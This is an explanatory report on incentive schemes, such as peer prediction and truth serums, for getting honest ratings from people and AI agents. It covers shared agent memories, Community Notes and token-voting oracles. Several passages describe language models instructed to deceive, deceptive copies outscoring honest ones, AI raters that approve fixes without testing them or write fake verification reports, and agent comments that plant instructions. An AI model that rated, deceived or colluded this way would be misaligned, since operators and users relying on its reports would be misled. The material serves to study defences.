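In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014), workers on Mechanical Turk did the more tedious task of counting the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photo of a crowd. The correct count was 34. Some workers first read that such images show 60 devices on average, a false hint meant to raise their answers. Others read the true average, 34.

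Each payment scheme was worth about five cents. Under plain agreement, workers got one cent plus a four-cent bonus if their count was within one of another worker's. Under a simplified Peer Truth Serum, the bonus was one cent for a match close to the stated average and six cents for a match anywhere else. The table shows how far the average answer was from 34.

| Payment | No hint | False hint (60) | True hint (34) |
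|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Bonus for a "reasonable" count | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer Truth Serum | not tested | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

With the false hint, the Peer Truth Serum cut the error by about 85% compared with flat pay (p = 0.009). Its advantage over plain agreement is less certain (p = 0.06). Paying six times as much for matches away from the stated average may also have warned workers not to trust that average, which could reduce the error even if they ignored the incentive. When Faltings and colleagues lowered the flat payment to one cent, the error with the false hint fell from 5.63 to 2.84, so the higher figure may overstate how badly people do without a bonus.

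The Bayesian truth serum did worse than flat pay, both without a hint and with either hint, probably because it confused workers. Only 78% of workers found its instructions clear, compared with 95% under the other schemes, and the share who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%.

Yet Faltings and colleagues had copied their description of the truth serum from an experiment in which it did well. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarises that experiment by John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw. The truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers performed best, while social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect. The workers were classifying a website's content, and it may be easier to predict how others will choose among a few categories than how many small objects they will count in a crowd.

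### Psychologists and students

The truth serum also seems to have helped in a 2012 survey of psychologists at American universities. Gao and colleagues describe the survey as the only earlier experiment designed to evaluate this kind of incentive. It asked 2,155 people anonymously whether they had used any of ten questionable research practices. The researchers told one group they would give more to a charity of the respondent's choice if their answers scored as more truthful under the truth serum. For the control group, the donation didn't depend on the answers.

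With the incentive, 22.5% admitted stopping data collection early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% without the incentive. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as one they had predicted rose from 27% to 35%. Only these two differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices. Admissions of falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, which could be chance (p = 0.07).

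The respondents saw only a link to the paper describing the formula, not the formula itself. The survey is therefore evidence that people admit more when they believe a rule rewards honesty. A different formula might have worked as well if respondents had been told that it rewarded honesty.

Students have responded to these incentives too. In an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, students graded each other's quizzes for bonus points. Those rewarded by a version of the Peer Truth Serum that scores across many answers got 6.9% of grades wrong, compared with 10.5% under plain agreement and 12% with a constant reward. Each group had only 14 to 16 students, and the groups did not differ significantly on two earlier quizzes, where each student graded fewer answers. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that the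 experiment doesn't show whether the students graded more carefully or were less strategic.

### Why the results differ

In the Halloween game, players already knew which sweet they had, so the rewards could only give them a reason to answer dishonestly. Counting cameras and grading quizzes take work, and the rewards gave people a reason to do it. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may suit tasks in which honesty takes much more effort than strategic reporting.

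Repetition also helps raters coordinate. The Halloween players had at least 20 rounds to find a better-paid strategy and could watch each other try. Someone who counts cameras once, without seeing other answers, can't learn to coordinate. Faltings and colleagues made both points in response to Gao and colleagues' results.

Rating a stored fix takes time, as counting cameras does, because the test takes ten minutes. But an AI agent that rates thousands of entries has far more rounds to learn from than the Halloween players had. For a future experiment, Gao and colleagues proposed randomly matching players with new peers in every round, which would make coordination harder.

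### Turning scores into reputation

An operator may want to use the scores to decide which raters to trust. The scores then need to reliably reflect the quality of each person's reports, not just give honest raters higher scores on average. Burrell and Schoenebeck call this reliability measurement integrity. They point out that a student who deserves a B would not accept an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F.

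Luck can easily hide the difference between two raters. Suppose one rater in the running example tests every fix and reports honestly, while another approves every fix without testing it, and both are scored by output agreement against honest peers. The table gives the chance of each ranking when the two raters rate different fixes.

| Fixes rated by each | Honest rater scores higher | Tie | Untested approval scores higher |
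|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 18% | 28% |
| 100 | 83% | 4% | 13% |

Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated a class in which each student grades four submissions per assignment from 0 to 10. The simulated students differed in effort and in how generously they graded. Burrell and Schoenebeck also used about 10,900 real peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, and treated the grades finally awarded as the truth.

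Most of the published rules were worse at identifying the better graders than a simple baseline that scores students by how close the grades they give are to the average. But the rules that measured grader quality best were also very easy to exploit by strategic reporting. A rule's theoretical guarantee only roughly predicted how well it resisted such strategies in practice.

The determinant rule, which has one of the strongest guarantees, gave every student zero until Burrell and Schoenebeck made major changes to the setting. With 11 possible grades, it needs each pair of students to have graded 22 of the same items, far more than most pairs would share.

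Burrell and Schoenebeck added a statistical model of how graders behave. It estimates each person's bias and reliability, so a student who always grades one point too low can still score well. For some rules, adding the model improved both the measurement of quality and the resistance to strategic reporting. A memory operator could try something similar, but would need a realistic model of the errors raters make.

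### Workers who copy a language model

Crowd workers can now easily ask a language model for the answer instead of working it out themselves. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers did this when summarising text. The paper deals with multiple-choice answers, which have no writing style for a detector to analyse.

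Copied answers can look like careful, independent ratings that agree. Suppose a model reads the stored fixes without running them and approves half. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two raters who both submit the model's verdicts each earn 0.5, the same as if they had both rated by first letter. Raters who test the fixes and report honestly each earn 0.178.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues propose that the operator also get a model's verdict on each item. The system then compares each item only with others that received the same verdict from that model. In the example, the two copiers match every time, whether they rate the same fix or different ones, so they earn zero. Honest raters still earn 0.178 if the model's verdicts are no better than guesses, but less if the model can already predict the test results, because the score rewards only what raters add to the model's verdict.

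Zhang and colleagues tested this on two sets of human labels. In one, workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, workers and experts had made 10,461 comparisons between answers from language models. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied labels from GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing.

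| Scoring rule | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 66% | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Correlated agreement | 84% | 92% | 89% | 70% |
| Correlated agreement, comparing items with the same model verdict | 85% | 94% | 91% | 85% |

The new rule improved on ordinary correlated agreement slightly for the comments and by a lot for the preferences. In the worst tenth of simulations on the preferences, ordinary correlated agreement scored 43% or less, so it tended to rank cheaters above real workers. The new rule scored 77% or less in its worst tenth. The operator often needs model verdicts for only half of the items, and sometimes for only a fifth.

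The method works best if the operator uses the same model as the cheaters. When the two models differed, copied labels often still agreed with human labels more than random answers would. Some of the real workers had probably cheated too, which would make any method look less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers workers who copy or guess on some items and answer the rest honestly. It doesn't cover a worker who does the work and then combines the result with a model's answer, for instance by approving a fix if it passes the test or the model rates it sound. Zhang and colleagues think catching this may require many checks against the truth.

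For a memory gate, the method could detect AI raters that only read a fix when they should have run it, if the operator's model reads the fix much as those raters do.

### Small models scoring larger ones

An operator might also need to score written answers instead of clicks. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, developed a way to do this with a language model much weaker than the ones it scores. Several models answer the same question, and the weak model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one answer is before and after reading another. The answer it has just read earns

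$$\ln \Pr(\text{other answer} \mid \text{this answer}) - \ln \Pr(\text{other answer})$$

The expert never has to decide which answer is right. If reading one answer raises the expert's probability for the other from 10% to 40%, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 10% to 5%, the score is about −0.69.

If all the models share a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium yields a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues also proved that honesty remains close to an equilibrium when the priors differ, if there are enough answering models and experts and their priors come from the same population.

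The researchers first tested the scores as a training signal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it again to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The scores came from an expert model with only 135 million parameters. This second round recovered most of the lost accuracy, and more of it than training on the direct judgements of a 7-billion-parameter model did.

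They then compared honest models with copies instructed to deceive. Direct judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer prediction still worked with a size gap of more than 100 times. It often worked better with a smaller expert. When an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 79% of questions. A Qwen expert with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%.

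Qiu and colleagues explain that a misleading answer harms a weak expert's forecast more than a capable expert's, because the weak expert has to rely on what it reads, while the capable one can often predict the other answer by itself. The same pattern held for a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

The next table uses right and wrong answers instead of honest and deceptive models. It gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether the answer was correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

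| Parameters of the expert or judge | 0.135 billion | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct judgement | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. A capable expert may rely little on what it reads, which could explain a weak correlation between scores and correctness but not a negative one. An operator would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose the expert, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

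The correlation between score and accuracy also varied by subject. When results were averaged by field, it was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. If memory entries behave like these questions, the method would be better suited to reasoning about why a fix works than to isolated facts. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the model sizes at which the method works may have changed.

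### Collusion among AI models

Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover a single model that deviates from honesty, not a group. To see what might happen with a group, they had four copies of Llama 3.1 8B answer questions and instructed one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With the 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher with two deceptive copies, and the results were mixed with three.

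This is a mild form of collusion, because the deceptive copies followed their instructions separately and didn't agree on what to say. A coalition that agreed on one false answer beforehand would probably score higher, because its members' answers would be much easier to predict from each other.

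## Rating systems in use and how they have been manipulated

Three services appeared in 2026 that let AI agents with different owners share and rate what they have learned. These services have had little time to attract abuse. Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X, has a longer record, as do services that settle disputed questions by having token holders vote.

| System | What raters submit | What raters earn | How ratings become decisions | Evidence of manipulation |
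|---|---|---|---|---|
| cq | A confirmation or a flag | Nothing yet | They move a confidence score that affects ranking; a person approves shared entries | None described by its operator |
| Stack Overflow for Agents | Votes, replies and reports of what worked | Reputation | Readers weigh the reports attached to each post | None described by its operator |
| Cairn | A score from 0 to 1, with reasons | Nothing | A formula averages recent scores | Simulated |
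| Community Notes | "Helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" | Influence over later decisions | A statistical model looks for agreement across viewpoints | Simulated, plus reports of partisan rating on X |
| Kleros and UMA | A vote on a disputed question | Money for voting with the majority | The majority answer wins | A disputed vote on a live market in 2025 |

### cq

In March 2026, Mozilla.ai, an AI company founded by Mozilla, released cq, a collection of short pieces of advice that coding agents search before starting unfamiliar work. The launch post, *cq*, gives the example that Stripe, a payments service, returns a success code even when it has refused a request for exceeding the rate limit. After using an entry, an agent can confirm that it helped or flag it as wrong or out of date.

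Every entry starts with a confidence of 0.5. According to an independent review of the source code, also titled *cq*, each confirmation adds 0.1 and each flag subtracts 0.15. Confidence therefore tends to rise when more than 60% of reports are confirmations. In the running example, an honest report raises the confidence of a sound fix by 0.05 on average (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.15) and lowers that of a broken fix by 0.15.

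In the index formula described at the start, each report counts for less as reports accumulate, but in cq a report has the same effect however many came before it. Four false flags would lower an entry's confidence from 1.0 to 0.4, whether five or five hundred agents had confirmed it. cq ranks search results by relevance multiplied by confidence, so the entry would then rank below equally relevant advice that nobody had rated.

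Ratings alone don't decide what a team's agents see, however. Entries in the team's shared store stay invisible until a person approves them. Wilson (2026), who set out the plan for cq in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, concedes that reviewers can only judge whether an entry looks correct, general and safe. They can't recreate the conditions in which the agent observed it. Approval therefore works best against entries that look wrong and may well let through a plausible false fact.

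Reviewers can also be careless. *First Line of Defense for cq*, a Mozilla.ai post, warns that people tend to trust automated decisions over their own judgement, and describes a checklist meant to slow them down. Before the developer sees an entry drawn from a coding session, a check marks it as clean, mildly worrying or seriously worrying, and proposes a rewrite if the problem is serious. In one example, an agent fixes a memory leak by removing a "redundant" loop. The program runs faster, but the loop also validated incoming data, and without that validation attackers can tamper with the database. An agent that tested this fix for speed would honestly confirm it. The post acknowledges that a developer with a deadline may still approve entries without scrutiny.

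Several of cq's better-known defences are planned but not yet implemented. The table combines findings from the code review with Mozilla.ai's own description of its hosted service, *cq exchange*.

| Part of cq | State |
|---|---|
| Confirmations, flags and a confidence score | Built |
| Human approval for a team's shared store | Built |
| A public store that any agent can search | Built, but only Mozilla.ai can add entries |
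| More weight for confirmations from independent organisations | Planned; the reviewed code used simple addition and subtraction |
| Falling confidence after 90 days without a confirmation | Planned |
| Verified identities, reputation and alerts about unusual activity | Planned |

The plan to count organisations would stop one company from promoting an entry by running more agents, provided that it couldn't easily register more organisations. Confirmations from three agents at three organisations could outweigh 800 from agents at two. *Architecture*, part of cq's documentation, also describes showing which families of AI models confirmed an entry. That would help an agent notice when all the support comes from copies of one model, which may share a mistake.

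Wilson also considers asking contributors for a deposit that they lose if their entry proves bad. But a rich company could "pay to pollute" by accepting the loss in order to plant advice such as "Always use our API", which is another example of the problem of outside gains. Wilson would therefore give deposits less weight than independent confirmations and human review.

Wilson also suggests making it easy to confirm an entry and hard to propose one. That should bring in more ratings and fewer junk entries. But a vendor needs to get a bad entry in only once, and easy confirmation would then help it raise the entry's confidence score with fake accounts.

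None of this has had a real test in public. Outsiders can't yet nominate entries for the public store, so a vendor has no direct way to plant one. Mozilla.ai is building a nomination process, and the planned defences will matter much more once it opens.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, opened a separate service for coding agents in June 2026. Agents can post an unsolved question, an account of a bug and its fix, or a design that works for many similar programs. The service comes with instructions for the agent to show its draft to a person before publishing.

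Other agents and developers who try the solution then report whether it worked, what they had to change and under what conditions. They can also vote and reply. The service displays this evidence with the post instead of selecting one official answer, so each reader decides whether a fix suits their setup, which helps when a fix works only on Linux or only on Windows.

According to Stack Overflow, agents earn reputation by verifying posts rather than by writing them. This rewards raters for work that mostly benefits other people. Whether it also rewards honesty depends on how the service scores verification reports, and the announcement doesn't give a formula. If every report earned the same reputation, an agent could earn it without running anything. If reports earned reputation by agreeing with earlier ones, agents would have a reason to hide rare failures, as they do under output agreement.

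A written report is only slightly harder to fake than a click. The company justifies the service by arguing that AI has made plausible answers easy to produce, while verifying them still takes a lot of work. But a language model can just as easily write a plausible report of a verification, including a version number and a minor change that it supposedly had to make.

The main protection is that developers register their agents through their own Stack Overflow accounts, so an agent's conduct affects its owner's standing. An owner with years of reputation has a lot to lose from a false report, but the owner of a new account has little, so the protection also depends on how much influence the service gives newcomers.

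The published accounts describe the launch but not how well verification has worked since. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own*, developers' practical questions are likely to be about incentives and integration details.

### Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm et al., 2026) presents Cairn, a system that collects ratings of the things agents use, such as websites, software tools and other agents. An agent looks up a tool before using it and rates it afterwards. Agents could rate stored fixes the same way, though Cairn's records are about the tools.

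A rating consists of a score *s*, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and a weight *w*. The weight is 1 if the rater used the tool and 0.5 if the rater only inspected it. Cairn keeps two totals for each tool, α for good evidence and β for bad. They define a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate, and both start at 1. When a rating arrives *t* days after the previous one, Cairn shrinks the old evidence and adds the new:

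$$\alpha \leftarrow 1+(\alpha-1)\,2^{-t/3}+ws \qquad \beta \leftarrow 1+(\beta-1)\,2^{-t/3}+w(1-s)$$

Old ratings thus lose half their weight every three days. To calculate the published score, Cairn first works out how much evidence remains, *n* = α + β − 2, and a confidence *c* = *n*/(*n* + 3). The score is

$$c\,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}+(1-c)\,\frac{1}{2}$$

A tool without ratings scores 0.5 with zero confidence, which distinguishes it from a tool that many raters have found mediocre. One rating of 0 lowers it only to 0.46, so a single hostile rater has little effect on the score.

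If ten agents try a fix on the same day and it works for eight of them, its score is 0.69. With no further ratings, the score falls to 0.63 after three days and 0.51 after two weeks. Cairn stops recommending the fix after about nine days, when the confidence drops below 0.3. Chard and colleagues chose fast decay because online services change, and a tool that worked last month may be broken now. Fast decay suits a memory store less well, because agents may need a fix for an obscure error only a few times a year.

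Fast decay also makes a good record easy to overturn, because an attacker needs to outnumber only the recent raters. If one honest agent a day reports that a fix worked, the accumulated evidence never amounts to more than about five fresh ratings. The fix's score settles at 0.72, and five false reports of failure on the same day would cut it to just under 0.50.

Chard and colleagues tested the formula in simulations where agents answered each other's requests and then rated the answers. Some agents gave wrong answers, some gave all the other agents a score of 0, and some colluded by praising each other and condemning everyone else. Others behaved well at first and behaved badly later.

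While dishonest raters were a minority, Cairn almost never classified an honest agent as bad, and it identified 95% of the agents that turned bad before the simulation ended. When the agents that scored everyone 0 approached half of the population, it began to classify nearly all the honest agents as bad. Colluding groups also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

The failure is abrupt because the formula is essentially an average. If honest raters give a good agent 1 and a share *d* of raters give it 0, its average is 1 − *d*, which falls below 0.5 once more than half the raters are dishonest. Honest agents in the simulation always answered correctly, so this is close to the best case. A sound fix that works for 80% of people averages 0.8 × (1 − *d*), which falls below 0.5 when *d* exceeds 37.5%. The majority vote in the running example has the same limit, about 38 adversaries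 in 100.

How agents used the scores also mattered. The table shows how well Cairn identified agents that always answered wrongly, measured by F1, which combines the share of bad agents caught with the share of accusations that were correct. A perfect F1 is 1.

| How agents choose whom to ask | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often if the score is higher | 0.94 |
| Only if the score is at least 0.5 and the confidence at least 0.2 | 0.07 |

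Under the last policy, agents stopped sending requests to peers with low scores, so nobody gathered the further evidence needed to identify the bad ones. A memory gate that hides every low-rated entry has the same problem. Occasionally retrieving low-rated entries would help, though some users would then get bad advice.

Written warnings may also fail to reach the agents that need them. Cairn lets an agent describe a task, then searches earlier raters' comments for suitable tools. In a test on 933 real ratings, the right tool appeared among the first five results 72% of the time for most tools, but 34% for tools with mostly bad ratings. Comments about failures resemble a task description less closely than comments about successes do. An agent therefore can't tell from a tool's absence whether others have found it unsafe.

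Chard and colleagues also compared ratings with votes on Moltbook, a live social network where AI agents award each other upvotes and a running total called karma. They had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 active agents. The ratings had almost no correlation with upvotes (0.03) or karma (0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents with poor ratings and 116 for agents with good ratings.

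This suggests that agents' votes can measure something other than quality, even without an attack. However, no independent test established which comments were good, which weakens the evidence. A second language model's judgments correlated with the first's at 0.85, but the two models may share biases. The first model also flagged 18 comments that tried to give instructions to whoever read them. These were real attempts to manipulate agents, unlike the dishonest ratings in the simulations.

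### How these services reward raters

None of the three services describes rewarding raters through peer prediction or a truth serum. Cairn and the working version of cq offer no reward for a rating, and Stack Overflow hasn't explained how verification earns reputation. Wilson's plan for reputation in cq would reward an agent when others confirm an entry it wrote. Raters would gain nothing from rating accurately, and a group of agents could build reputations by confirming each other's entries.

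This may matter less when the rater is an AI agent that simply follows instructions. The files supplied with cq include instructions for an agent to confirm what worked and flag what didn't, and the agent has no interest of its own in doing otherwise. Cairn can have a small language model rate each tool automatically after use. In both cases, honest rating takes almost no effort from the owner. But owners can change the instructions, so rewards would still be needed to influence those who gain from a false rating.

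*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025), a proposal for ranking AI agents, comes closer to the theory. Agents would regularly report how often they used other agents and how well those agents performed. Those that report reliably would rank slightly higher or earn credits towards fees. The operator would audit 1% to 5% of the reports at random and reduce the influence of agents caught lying.

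Even if an audit always exposes a lie, the penalty must exceed 100 times the gain from lying when the operator audits 1% of reports, or 20 times the gain at 5%. Many audits would miss the lie. For example, one of the proposed checks compares the number of calls reported by both sides, which can reveal invented calls but not a successful call reported as a failure. To catch that kind of lie, the operator would need trustworthy evidence of the call's result.

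### Community Notes

On X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X publishes a note only if an algorithm classifies it as helpful. The system is much larger than any shared agent memory. By June 2025, about 1.15 million people had submitted 133 million ratings on 1.87 million notes. Facebook and TikTok have adopted versions of the system.

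Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the algorithm in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. It treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n* as

$$\mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to approve, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion, which the algorithm infers from the ratings. If the two numbers have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It publishes a note if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

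For example, suppose μ is 0.17 and all raters have average generosity ($i_u$ = 0) and an opinion of either +0.7 or −0.7. A partisan note with $i_n$ = 0.1 and $f_n$ = 0.8 gets a predicted rating of 0.83 from raters at +0.7 and −0.29 from those at −0.7. If 90% of raters are at +0.7, the note's average is 0.72. A neutral note with $i_n$ = 0.5 gets 0.67 from everyone. A simple average would favour the partisan note, but Community Notes would publish only the neutral one.

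This protects against a one-sided crowd, which is useful when a good entry should satisfy everyone. But it would be a poor rule for fixes that work on only one operating system. If the scale ran from Linux users to Windows users, the algorithm would reject a reliable Linux fix as biased.

Community Notes raters earn influence instead of money. The algorithm ignores a person's ratings unless at least two thirds of them match the final verdicts on the notes. On X, volunteers must also build up a record of ratings that match the outcome before they may write notes. This is a form of output agreement with the whole crowd as the peer, so it also gives raters an incentive to predict what others will say.

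In the running example, such a filter couldn't distinguish a careful rater from one who approves everything. Suppose the crowd reaches the right verdict on every fix. A careful rater agrees with it on 80% of sound fixes and all broken ones, or 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 = 83% of all fixes. Someone who approves every fix without testing it agrees only on the sound ones, which are also 5/6, or 83%, of the total. After ten ratings each, the filter would exclude about 7% of each group by chance.

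Truong and colleagues ran the real algorithm on invented ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful and which raters were dishonest. Each simulation had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X.

The algorithm could make many errors even when raters were honest. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it left only 1.3% of the helpful ones unpublished. With realistic gaps in the ratings, it typically left more than 40% unpublished. The unpublished share exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in how generously they rated. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

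Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who rated helpful notes as unhelpful and other notes normally. When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published no helpful notes. The bad raters didn't need to coordinate, as long as each voted down notes that seemed likely to be published.

The filter explains why the collapse was sudden. While bad raters were rare, their ratings disagreed with the verdicts, so the filter excluded most of them. At about 12%, they began to change the verdicts to match their ratings, and the filter no longer flagged them as unreliable. A memory gate that selects raters by their agreement with its own past decisions could fail in the same way. Trusted tests avoid this problem because dishonest raters can't change the results.

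Bad raters who targeted only notes on one side of the opinion scale could censor that side and leave the other almost untouched. The effect became visible when they made up about 5% of raters. At about 20%, they suppressed every helpful note they targeted, and the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from about 20% to 1%. Fewer bad raters were needed when honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly from one side. Depending on these conditions, 5% to 19% was enough to suppress nine tenths of the targeted notes.

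A sharp fall in published notes on one side could be a sign of an attack. To notice it, the operator would have to classify the notes by side correctly, and the algorithm's own estimates of the notes' bias become unreliable during an attack. Truong and colleagues suggest looking instead for raters who repeatedly undervalue notes that the system publishes.

These thresholds come entirely from simulations and depend on how the researchers modelled raters. The evidence from X itself is less direct. Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating, and research showing that contributors often want to correct their political opponents. They also cite figures showing that X published only 8.3% of the notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. These figures are consistent with a system that misses many helpful notes, but they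 don't show that anyone manipulated the ratings, because many notes may have been poor or received too few ratings.

### Paying people to vote with the majority

Kleros and UMA pay people to vote with the majority. They settle questions that blockchain programs can't check, such as whether a seller delivered what was promised. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and a larger deposit raises the chance of selection. Jurors who vote with the majority share a fee and part of the deposits of those who don't. The losing side can appeal to a larger jury. UMA lets everyone who has deposited tokens vote, with one vote per token, and fines those who vote against the majority or don't vote.

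Giving votes in proportion to tokens removes the usual advantage of fake accounts, because someone who splits 1,000 tokens among 100 accounts still has 1,000 votes. But it also lets anyone buy influence directly. Conditional bribes are also a threat, because the payments reward agreement.

A dispute in March 2025 showed how much influence a large token holder can have. People had bet about $7 million on Polymarket, a betting site, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Polymarket settles disputed outcomes through UMA, whose token holders vote on the answer. They chose "yes", although the two governments didn't sign a deal until 30 April. According to press reports at the time, one holder used three accounts to cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes.

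If a bare majority decides, someone with a quarter of the votes needs just over a third of the rest to win. The reward rule makes those votes easier to get, because a voter who believes the answer is "no" but expects the large holder's "yes" side to win earns more by voting "yes". UMA hides votes until the voting ends, but voters can discuss a dispute beforehand and announce how they intend to vote.

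Critics accused the large holder of manipulating the result to win bets. That would be a clear example of an outside gain, but the reported size of the vote doesn't prove the motive. Other voters may have read the question differently, or followed what they expected the majority to do. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome went against its users' expectations, but refused refunds.

As with the junk words in Google Image Labeler, nobody had to break into the system, but here money changed hands. In August 2025, UMA began accepting proposed answers to Polymarket questions only from an approved list of proposers. This should reduce the number of bad proposals that reach a vote, but token holders still decide disputes, and large holders still get one vote per token.
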